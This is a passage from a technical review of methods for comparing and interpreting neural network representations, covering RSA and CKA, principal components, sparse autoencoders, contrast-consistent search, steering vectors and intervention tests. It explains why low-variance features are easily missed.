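Strong alignment still does not determine the distances between representations. If u and v in the 64-unit example were single units, the network with the reversed emphasis would be strongly aligned with the original, because each of its units is a rescaled copy of one of the original's, but its RSA score would still be 0.22. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge a similar problem with duplicate units. If the original had nine copies of the h unit, each with a ninth of the outgoing weight, the outputs would stay the same but the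 RSA score with the single-copy version would be 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi split the similarity matrix into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that does not, and show that the remainder can dominate RSA and CKA. Their claim that measures agree on hard tasks therefore applies to RSA only after the analyst removes this remainder.

The two sides also mean different things by "hard". Lampinen and colleagues call parity hard because it is nonlinear, whereas in the contravariance theory a task is hard if it forces a layer to use many units. A network can compute four-bit parity with a few rectifiers. If a task required only four units in a 64-unit layer, the theorem would guarantee a match for just 6% of the units. The small networks in the parity experiments therefore have plenty of room for different solutions.

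Bit strings may be a further obstacle because they are isolated points. Two networks can give the same output for every string and still bend in different places, as the two exclusive-or networks do. The argument from bends is more convincing for images or sounds, which vary almost continuously.

How far the theory applies to large networks depends on whether they are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they get larger, but they say that measuring it would require pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. They also predict that, among networks that perform well, regression scores should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA scores do. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the reverse, but their collection included many randomly weighted networks, which the theory does not cover. The prediction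 still needs to be tested on networks that perform well.

The theory gives good reason to expect large networks trained on the same demanding task to share features, but it gives much less support for inferring how many they share from a raw RSA score.

### Similarity as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, defend the standard measures in another way. They treat the similarity of two representations as a question of how well one can reconstruct the other, and the answer depends on which maps the analyst allows. For each direction they calculate

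1 − (squared error of the best allowed map ÷ variance of the target),

and take the lower of the two scores. A wider range of maps can only raise the result. In the 64-unit example without noise, the choice matters a great deal for the network with the reversed emphasis:

| Allowed maps | Easy-only network | Hard-only network | Both features, emphasis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and one overall rescaling | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
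| Any linear map | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The researchers made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained image networks. In the fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91) closely followed the score for rotation with rescaling. Both measures can therefore be understood as estimates of what could be recovered from a representation by only rotating it and rescaling it as a whole. These operations cannot amplify a faint feature relative to the others, which is why the measures are sensitive to variance.

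They also prove that if each representation can reconstruct the other without loss, the two support every task equally well. The converse is false, since networks can match on a task and differ in everything else. In their experiments, the chance that one network's representation would work with another's output layer approached 100% as the reconstruction score approached 1.

This guarantee holds for perfect reconstruction and may fail when reconstruction is slightly imperfect. The easy-only network scores 0.90 in the table but performs at chance on h. If h had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the network would score 0.99 and still perform at chance on h. The experiments may not reveal such cases, because they tested networks on image classification, the task they were trained for, so the features that mattered probably had substantial variance. They also did not include transformers. A score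 near 1 is good evidence that two networks share their strong features, but an analyst interested in a weak feature has to test it separately.

### Whitening and other remedies

Unequal variances cause much of the trouble, and whitening makes them equal. It rotates a representation onto its principal components and divides each by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Like the rescaling in the first section, this gives e and h equal variance, but together they account for only 2/64, or 3%, of the total.

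The next table shows linear CKA between the 64-unit layer and four other networks under several treatments. Each network's noise is the same size as the original's but unrelated to it, and the number of inputs is very large.

| Treatment | Same features, same emphasis | Same features, emphasis reversed | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
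| Whiten all directions | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Remove the noise directions | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the noise directions, then whiten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Use only inputs with the same e | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Whitening alone ranks the networks correctly, but the scores are so low that they are easily confused with chance similarity. Two unrelated whitened representations with 64 directions score about 64/M by chance on M inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.06, twice the true score of two networks that compute the same features. The analyst can estimate the chance score by shuffling the inputs and then subtract it.

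A worse problem arises if the noise is not random, because two networks may pass on the same irrelevant properties of the input. If they shared all 62 noise signals but neither of their computed features, their similarity score would be 0.97 with whitening and 0.09 without it.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older family of measures, includes whitening because it sets the variances of directions to 1 before matching them. One version that Wu and colleagues describe first keeps only the strongest components that together explain 99% of the variance. In the example, this would keep 62 of the 64 directions. A 75% cut-off would work far better, keeping only e, h and the two strong noise directions, but a 70% cut-off would drop h. The variances alone don't indicate which cut-off to use. Another version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation, which restores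 some of the original imbalance.

Removing irrelevant components before whitening gives the best results in the table. Removing them without whitening barely changes the ranking, so both steps are necessary. Removal is feasible in the last layer before the outputs, because the output weights show which directions the network can use. In earlier layers, a direction affects the output through further nonlinear steps, and in a brain the relevant weights are unknown, so the analyst would have to identify the relevant directions by intervening on them. Removing directions because they look unimportant would risk discarding the weak features that the comparison is meant to find.

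Choosing inputs requires less knowledge of the network. Holding e constant stops a network that has only e from scoring as similar. The other scores stay low because the noise remains, but if many inputs share the same values of e and h, the analyst can average the representations within each such group. With 100 inputs per group, the noise variance falls by a factor of 100 and the three networks that contain h all score close to 1. This works only if the noise is unrelated to h. The analyst should also check that distances in one feature do not predict distances in another, because the experiments with added pixels show that balancing how often features occur together is not enough.

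Using several similarity measures helps when they allow different maps between representations. For the network with the reversed emphasis, ignoring noise, linear regression predicts each network perfectly from the other, while CKA is 0.22. Together, these scores are evidence that the two networks contain the same features in different proportions. For the easy-only network, CKA is 0.99, but regression explains 100% of the variance in one direction and 90% in the other, so the easy-only network is missing something.

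Wu and colleagues instead combine measures into a single score. They turn each measure's similarities into a graph of links between models, then strengthen links that several measures support. The combined score separated families of vision models more sharply than any single measure. But they defined the families by architecture and training method, so this result does not test whether the score detects shared computations. If most of the measures favour high-variance features, combining them may reinforce that bias. Combining them would also hide the disagreement between regression and CKA that identifies the reversed network, so the individual scores are worth reporting alongside the combined one.

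## Searching for features without labels

Unlike a probe or a regression, a search for features without labels has only the activity itself to work from, so it needs a rule for deciding which patterns to report. The usual rules favour patterns that account for a lot of the variance, so the results can omit a low-variance feature with no sign that anything is missing. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features with the strongest signals and neglects others that matter to behaviour.

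### Keeping the top principal components

Analysts often simplify a layer by keeping only its first few principal components. In the 64-unit example, the first four components have variances 9, 2, 2 and 1, and the hard feature h lies along the fourth. The table shows the results of feeding the simplified activity to the network's own outputs.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Accuracy on e | Accuracy on h |
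|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| First three | 72% | 100% | 50% |
| First four | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| All except the first | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The fourth component adds less than 6% of the variance but raises accuracy on h from chance to perfect.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. When they kept only two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they instead dropped the top components, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

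They also trained networks to compute parity alongside one to four easy features. With one easy feature, parity separated along the third component. Each additional easy feature pushed it back by one, to the sixth component with four. The researchers were surprised that a single easy feature took up two components, since one would have been enough. They expect that in a model with hundreds of features, some complex but important ones would be obscured by easier ones in any typical plot. This extrapolates from networks with at most five features, but the arithmetic supports it, because every feature or noise direction with a higher variance than h pushes h further down the list of components.

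A scatter plot of the first two components showed only two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Plots made with t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, worked better. When there was one easy feature, they also clearly showed the clusters for parity.

The 64-unit example suggests why. If the noise is normally distributed, two inputs with the same value of e and similar values along the two strong noise directions differ by a squared distance of about 8, give or take 1.5, along the other 60 directions. A difference in h raises this to 12. An input's nearest neighbours therefore mostly share its value of h, even though h has little effect on distances across the whole data set.

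This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. Four easy features and one hard one can produce 32 clusters, and the plot doesn't show which gaps belong to which feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that with four easy features, parity would have been hard to spot without first marking its values on the plot.

### Simplified models on harder data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings like those described earlier, again nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier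 position (a key).

The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few directions and ran the model again.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose nesting pattern had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

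The leading directions captured coarse properties, such as the parity of a bracket's depth (whether it was odd or even), but missed finer distinctions between depths. A simplification therefore does not always lose parity-like features.

The gap also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the model's correct predictions stayed the same. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a head that helped copy words from earlier in the code had the largest effect. Reducing it to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

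The experiments leave two explanations open. The training strings may have lacked the variation needed for the harder strings, and if so, fitting the directions on harder data would help. Or the necessary features may have been present but weak, as expected from representation bias. Friedman and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not measure how much variance the missing features explained.

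### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A layer can store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Principal component analysis cannot separate these features, because a layer of 64 units has only 64 components. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, a form of the dictionary learning described earlier, to try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity x into a long list of numbers z, called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. It then approximates x as x′, the sum of the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its latent.

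Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train theirs with a standard loss:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty keeps most latents at zero. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and adds a length a along its own direction, at right angles to everything else. If no latent represents it, the squared error is a² each time it occurs. If one does, the best value for the latent is a − λ/2, because the penalty shrinks it, and the average loss falls by

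p(a − λ/2)².

This holds only if a is greater than λ/2. A weaker feature gets no latent, however common it is. Giving a latent to a rare but strong feature still reduces the loss, because the penalty applies only when the latent is active. But if the dictionary is too small for every feature, giving latents to common features reduces the loss more.

In the 64-unit example, e and h each need two latents, one for each sign. With λ = 1, the latents for e lower the loss by 6.25 and those for h by only 0.25. Latents for one of the strong noise directions would lower it by about 1.1 if the noise is normally distributed. A small dictionary would therefore leave out h, as keeping three principal components does. With λ = 2 or more, even a large dictionary would leave out h.

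Lampinen and colleagues inferred in 2024 that the squared error would bias autoencoders towards high-variance features, but they did not test this on an autoencoder. More recent experiments have tested how a feature's rarity affects its recovery. The corresponding claim about difficulty may not yet have a published test. Testing it would require training an autoencoder on a network that computes an easy and a hard feature equally well.

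### Rare features and larger dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features present in each sample. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones. All features were equally common in one data set, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about three in a million samples to six in a hundred. Feature strengths followed the same distribution throughout.

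When the feature frequencies varied, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%.

The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of the variance in this data set, which helps explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct the activity fairly well while missing most of the features.

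TopK provides the clearest evidence that uneven frequencies make features harder to recover, because it recovered 99.9% of them when they were equally common. The other three recovered almost none even then, so rarity cannot be the only reason they failed. Some features were also so rare that an autoencoder may have seen too few examples to learn them, whatever its loss function.

Rarity can also make features easier to recover, provided all of them are rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoders generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Features are easier to tell apart when few are present at once. A feature that is much rarer than the others is still at a disadvantage.

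Evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody has a full list of the true features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with labels that people gave to photographs. One rare label was for birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for it showed such a bird. The paper suggests that the quality of a match depends on how common the concept is, as well as on errors in the labels.

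Larger dictionaries find more rare features but do not remove the bias toward common ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites work by Templeton and colleagues in which larger autoencoders found some rarer concepts but apparently still missed a vast number. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs find the same features, reports that in synthetic data, a feature's frequency was more strongly linked to how reliably autoencoders learned it when the dictionary was larger.

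The type of autoencoder also matters. In the study of human labels, with DINOv2 representations, one type's match with the labels peaked at 512 latents and then declined, while TopK's generally improved up to 2,048. Untrained autoencoders also match more labels when they have more latents, so the study subtracts their score from the trained ones' score.

The activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of this residual, and over 90% of the variation in its size, with a linear function of the original activity. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly had high error on the same pieces of text. These results don't show that the residual contains the hard features a network uses.

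One way to look for features that an autoencoder has missed is to search the residual, which is what remains after subtracting the features it has already found. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this in a toy model. If exactly one missing feature is active in an input, the residual should point roughly in that feature's direction, so the residuals from many such inputs form clusters around the missing features. In a real network, though, an analyst can't tell which inputs contain exactly one missing feature.

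*Decoding Dark Matter* proposes training a separate autoencoder on text about a narrow subject, where a concept that is rare overall may be common. It also uses a loss that gives more weight to poorly reconstructed inputs. Specialised training is promising if the analyst already suspects which subject matters, but the search then relies on a prior idea of what to find.

### Searching for what a language model believes

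A search for a particular feature can also find the wrong one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true without telling the method which statements are true. For each question, the researcher writes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

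(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than the model's knowledge would fit this pattern.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions can minimise the contrast-consistent search loss as well as truth can. For example, the property could be whether a question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not, both terms of the loss are zero. The loss therefore does not favour truth over other such properties, although the proof does not show that a linear probe could read every one of them from a real model.

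The experiments used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%. Principal component analysis and a clustering method separated the texts by the added word, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs. When each text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

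These methods favour the most prominent feature even though the two texts in each pair differ only in the answer. The method based on principal components uses the difference between the two representations. Anything that "Banana" adds equally to both texts largely cancels out, so the separation must come from an interaction between the added word and the answer. Truth is also an interaction, because whether "positive" is correct depends on the review, and so is agreement with Alice, because it depends on what she said. All three are exclusive-ors involving the answer, and the first principal component follows whichever has the largest variance.

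Farquhar and colleagues note that the method may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, without finding any representation of her beliefs.

In a subtler test, the prompt stated that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but did not include her answer to the question at hand. On these texts, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other methods mostly gave the correct topic. Accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions also depended on the prompt, and was higher when it included instructions to interpret each question literally.

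The experiments used T5-11B, a fine-tuned version of it and Chinchilla-70B, so they do not show which features would be most prominent in a current model, though the proof does not depend on the model. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar problems even if they add more consistency rules, because a model that predicts human writing needs to represent many people's beliefs, and these can be just as consistent as its own.

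### Planting a known feature

An analyst can measure what a search is able to find by adding a feature to the activity:

1. Choose a random direction and a random fraction p of the inputs.
2. Add a vector of length c in that direction to the activity for those inputs.
3. Run the search as usual.
4. Compare the directions it finds with the planted one, and check whether the matching component or latent picks out the altered inputs.
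5. Repeat with smaller values of c and p until the search fails.

In the 64-unit example, suppose the analyst plants a feature in one of the weak noise directions and keeps three principal components. The feature will be among them only if the variance along its direction is greater than 2. This requires c to be at least 2.8 if the feature is present in half of the inputs, and at least 14 if it is present in only 1%, which is more than twice the length of e's difference vector.

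The analyst should choose the standard for a match in advance. In Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional space, the best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so a similarity of 0.4 would be very weak evidence that a feature had been recovered. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that published recovery percentages depend on the data, the autoencoder and the matching rule, so they don't establish a common recovery rate.

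This check is needed even when an autoencoder reconstructs the activity well. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like those between "dog" and "animal". Matryoshka autoencoders matched the planted features best but reconstructed the activity poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed it well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features.

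The scoring method also needs testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect autoencoder built from the planted features and several deliberately damaged ones. A useful score should clearly separate the perfect autoencoder from the damaged ones.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real network activity but forced their directions to stay close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A high score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

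Planted features are probably easier to find than natural ones, because they are independent of everything else and lie in a single direction. A search that misses a planted feature would also miss similar natural ones, but a search that finds it may still miss a natural feature of the same strength. An analyst who can train a network could plant a more realistic feature by adding an output for parity, as in the controlled experiments.

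### Testing the simplified network

Another check is to replace a layer's activity with its simplified version, run the rest of the network and compare its outputs with the originals. This comparison should be made separately for each output or type of input, because an average can hide a missing feature. Suppose the simplified version lacks a feature h that the network needs for a fraction q of the test inputs. If its outputs match the originals on half of those inputs and on all the others, the overall agreement is 1 − q/2. That is 99% when q is 2%, and 60% when q is 80%.

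The test data should therefore include many cases that the network gets right but that simple rules would get wrong. If agreement falls on these cases, the analyst can refit the simplification with some of them included and test it on the rest. If agreement then rises, this suggests that the original sample lacked the necessary variation. If it stays low, the feature may be present but too weak for the method to keep.

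A simplified model that matches the original on one hard test may not match it on another. Friedman and colleagues also simplified their bracket model by making each position attend only to its highest-scoring earlier position. This version matched the original on new nesting patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

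## Checking a finding by intervention

An analyst using a probe, a regression or an unsupervised search may find a feature that has no effect on what the network does. To test for an effect, the analyst changes the network's activity directly and records which outputs change. A common method uses the difference vector, which is the average representation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent.

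### Shifting activity along a difference vector

1. Calculate the difference vector on one set of inputs.
2. On held-out inputs, add a multiple of it to the representation where the feature is absent, and subtract the same multiple where the feature is present.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activity and record every output, including those for other features.
4. Repeat with other multiples, and with random vectors of the same length.

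In the 64-unit example, a full shift has length 6 along u for the easy feature e and length 2 along v for the hard feature h. An output that depends only on a feature's sign changes once the shift passes halfway, which is 3 for e and 1 for h. The random vectors in step 4 are a baseline, because a long shift in any direction can disturb a weak feature. A random shift of length 6 would flip h on about 9% of inputs and e on almost none.

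Lampinen and colleagues intervened on one of their networks that compute an easy bit and parity. Shifting the activity along the easy bit's difference vector flipped the network's output for that bit on every test input and never changed its output for parity. Shifting it along parity's difference vector flipped only the parity output, unless the shift was extremely large. Parity needed a smaller shift than the easy bit. This fits the tenfold gap in variance, which for two balanced features makes the easy bit's difference vector about three times as long as parity's.

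Sampling error may explain why extreme shifts had side effects. As with the difference-vector probe described earlier, a chance imbalance in e distorts the estimated vector for h. If the imbalance is 10 percentage points, the estimate is 2v + 0.6u. Adding this vector once does not flip e, but adding it more than five times does.

The direction for parity accounted for little of the variance but fully controlled the parity output, so low variance does not imply low causal importance. The result is less surprising if the researchers intervened in the last hidden layer, where they made their other measurements of this network. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activity, so adding a difference vector changes an output by exactly the difference between its average with the feature present and its average with the feature absent. That difference is large for the feature's own output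 and close to zero for the output of an independent feature, so a network that computes both features accurately will nearly always pass the test. The test is more informative in earlier layers, where nonlinear steps still separate the activity from the output.

Moving every feature by the same distance biases the comparison. In the example, a step of length 2 flips h on every input and e on none, which makes h look more important. Measuring each step as a fraction of the feature's own difference vector avoids this. Measuring steps in standard deviations works poorly when features differ in prevalence. The difference vector of a balanced feature is two standard deviations long, but that of a feature present in 1% of inputs is about ten, so a step of two standard deviations would cover only a fifth of it.

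### When steering vectors fail in language models

Researchers also add difference vectors, called steering vectors, to a language model's activity to change its behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of texts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested this method on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set concerned one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Both texts in a pair contained the same question, but one ended with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that does not. Braun averaged the differences in the model's activity over 250 pairs at one of the middle layers, then added the result to its activity on new questions.

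For many behaviours the vectors worked on average, but on some questions they pushed the model away from the intended answer. Tan and colleagues (2024) had already found such reversals in two models. Braun identified two properties of the training activity that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups separate along that vector:

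d′ = distance between the two averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 along both directions of the 64-unit example gives a d′ of 6 for e and 2 for h. High-variance features might therefore be easier to steer, though Braun did not compare easy and hard features. A low-variance feature can still have a high d′ if little else varies along its direction.

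Low cosine similarity can also have a harmless cause. Suppose a behaviour moves the representation by 2v, while choosing answer A over B moves it by 6u. If A is the answer that shows the behaviour in half of the examples, half of the individual differences are 2v + 6u and the other half are 2v − 6u. They average to 2v, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average. In a layer just before a linear output, the average vector would work perfectly. Low similarity is therefore a warning, but it does not show why a vector fails. Braun's explanation is that models often represent a behaviour in a way that no single fixed shift can approximate.

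Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Changing the output by pushing along one direction is therefore not evidence that the model normally uses only that direction.

The problem persists in more recent work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering can vary substantially with the concept, prompt template, data set and layer, and can weaken when the inputs differ from those used to make the vector. It hypothesises that reliability depends on how strongly the two groups of activations separate, which is similar to Braun's second finding.

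Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look for the cause in the layers that follow the intervention. They measure curvature, which is how quickly the effect of a push changes as the push grows. Suppose a loss measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and adding a multiple α of a steering vector changes it by

−α + ½cα²,

where c is the curvature. With c = 4, a small push helps, but adding the whole vector raises the loss by 1. With c = 1, adding the whole vector lowers the loss by 0.5.

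The researchers removed from each steering vector the component along the directions of highest curvature. In typical settings, the new vector's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974, so the removed component made up at most about 5% of the squared length. But the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and by up to 12. Steering along the high-curvature directions alone moved 53–100% of cases the wrong way, depending on the condition. Here too, a component's size is a poor guide to its effect, though this small component is harmful.

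If adding a difference vector does not change the output, the feature may be irrelevant. But the step may also have been the wrong size for that input, or it may have pushed the activity outside the range that later layers can handle. An analyst should try several step sizes and look at results for individual inputs before ruling a feature out.

### How a strong push can hide a second mechanism

A successful intervention shows that changing a feature is sufficient to change an output, but not that the analyst has found everything that affects the output. In their 2025 overview, Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with regression, principal components or clustering. If those methods miss a low-variance feature, nobody tests it. An analyst who kept three principal components of the 64-unit layer would confirm that e matters but never test v.

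A very strong push can also conceal a feature that contributes to the same output. Suppose the 64-unit layer has a third output that is "yes" if e or h is present. It takes a third of the position along u, adds the position along v and 0.5, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The analyst starts with inputs where e is present and pushes them towards "absent":

| Push | Total if h is present | Total if h is absent | Answers that change |
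|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 | – |
| −6u | 0.5 | −1.5 | Half |
| −12u | −1.5 | −3.5 | All |

When the push is the correct length, half of the answers stay at "yes", which shows that something other than e can produce them. Doubling its length changes every answer, which makes e seem to be the only cause.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses related problems with removing components one at a time. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. A different problem arises when one mechanism suppresses a backup that would otherwise do the same job. Language models contain such backups, including attention heads that take over when an analyst disables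 the head that normally does the job.

The next table shows the strength of an output in two invented cases. In the first, either component alone produces the full output, and both together produce no more. In the second, the main component produces the full output and switches off a backup component that could produce 60% of it.

| Intervention | Two equal causes | Main component and backup |
|---|---|---|
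| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first (or main) component | 1 | 0.6 |
| Remove the second (or backup) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Activate only the first where neither was active | 1 | 1 |
| Activate only the second where neither was active | 1 | 0.6 |

Removing components one at a time misses both equal causes and the backup. Activating them one at a time finds all four. Mueller therefore recommends doing both, and counting a component as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. However, activation can also pick out components that could produce the behaviour but never do so on natural inputs.

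Simultaneous redundant causes are less well documented than backups, and it is unclear how common they are. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Tests that measure only the final output can also miss the steps that produce an intermediate feature. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, identified a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but not how the model computes it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the next word, and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. For a feature such as parity, this approach could reveal activity that carries the sum of the bits.

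### Driving a model with brain activity

Interventions can also make comparisons between brains and networks stricter. The regression scores described earlier measure how much variance a model and a brain share, whether or not that variance matters to a task. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) proposes replacing the activity of a model's layer with activity predicted from a brain recording. If the layer and the brain region correspond, the model should still recognise the object the person or animal saw.

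Researchers fitted linear maps from brain activity to several layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on photographs. They then fed the network brain responses to images left out of the fitting. In two fMRI studies of people, every visual region tested drove the network best when its responses were fed into later layers, even the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process an image. Recordings from macaques gave the same pattern. An ordinary comparison of shared variance in the macaque data had instead matched early regions with early layers and late regions with late ones.

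Sexton and Love conclude that most activity in early visual regions follows simpler properties of the image, but that these regions also carry information about object categories, probably sent back from later regions. Errors in the map might grow as they pass through the network and put early layers at a disadvantage, but the researchers respond that later layers of VGG-16 tended to remove added noise, and that early layers did work when the input to the map was an image instead of a brain recording. Their result is good evidence that a low-variance signal in early regions carries category information. It is weaker evidence that an early region and a late layer perform the same computation, because any region with readable category information could drive a late layer.

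Lampinen and colleagues point out that the method also cannot show that a model has captured everything the brain computes. If the 64-unit layer stood in for the brain, a model that computes only e would give the right answer for e every time and pass the test without computing h. To detect that h is missing, researchers would have to replace the brain's activity with activity predicted from the model and see which abilities disappear, which is seldom possible.

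### What a classifier learns from an imbalanced layer

The imbalance in variance can affect the behaviour of a new system trained on an existing representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on the representations of networks that had learned both easy and hard features. Each classifier had to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They varied how well the features predicted the label, then tested the classifiers on data in which only one of the two features was informative.

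When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As the features became better predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

The 64-unit example suggests a reason. Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent. Activity along u is three times as strong as along v, so the first update gives u three times the weight. The classifier multiplies that weight by activity that is also three times as strong, so e contributes nine times as much as h to its output. If the label is noisy, further training can correct this, because the best weights give two equally informative features equal influence. If e and h both predict the label perfectly, nothing in the data corrects the imbalance, and the solution that separates the two classes by the widest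 margin also gives e nine times the influence of h.

A feature's share of the variance is still useful to know, because it helps predict which feature a new classifier will use. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the same process may operate inside a network during training, with later layers favouring the features that earlier layers represent most strongly.

### Computing on encrypted data

In all these examples, the feature lies along a direction that an analyst could in principle find. In their 2025 overview, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that computation does not require such a direction. Homomorphic encryption lets a system compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that only someone with the key can read.

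A simplified version of one scheme uses a secret number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, choose a random multiple of 101 and add a small number that is odd for 1 and even for 0. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. Someone without the key can compute the exclusive-or of two encrypted bits by adding them:

- 1 becomes 7 × 101 + 7 = 714, and 0 becomes 4 × 101 + 4 = 408.
- 714 + 408 = 1,122 = 11 × 101 + 11, and 11 is odd, so the answer is 1.

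Both encrypted numbers are even, although they encrypt different bits. If the multiples are chosen at random from 1 to 9 times 101, the bit explains less than 0.001% of the variance, and a linear probe would do little better than chance. Intervention would also be confusing, because adding 1 to an encrypted number flips the bit but adding 2 does not.

This is a limiting case and a poor model of trained networks, mainly because it requires so much computation. The remainders grow with every operation, and once one of them passes 101 the answer may be wrong. Practical schemes need enormous numbers and extra steps to control this error, which makes them too slow for many uses. Training gives a network no obvious reason to do this extra computation. A network with a linear output layer also has to make its answers linearly readable by the time they reach that layer. Lampinen and colleagues suggest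 that such practical limits may help push brains and networks towards simpler representations. The example still shows that a system can use a feature without representing it in a readable form.

### Starting from a list of behaviours

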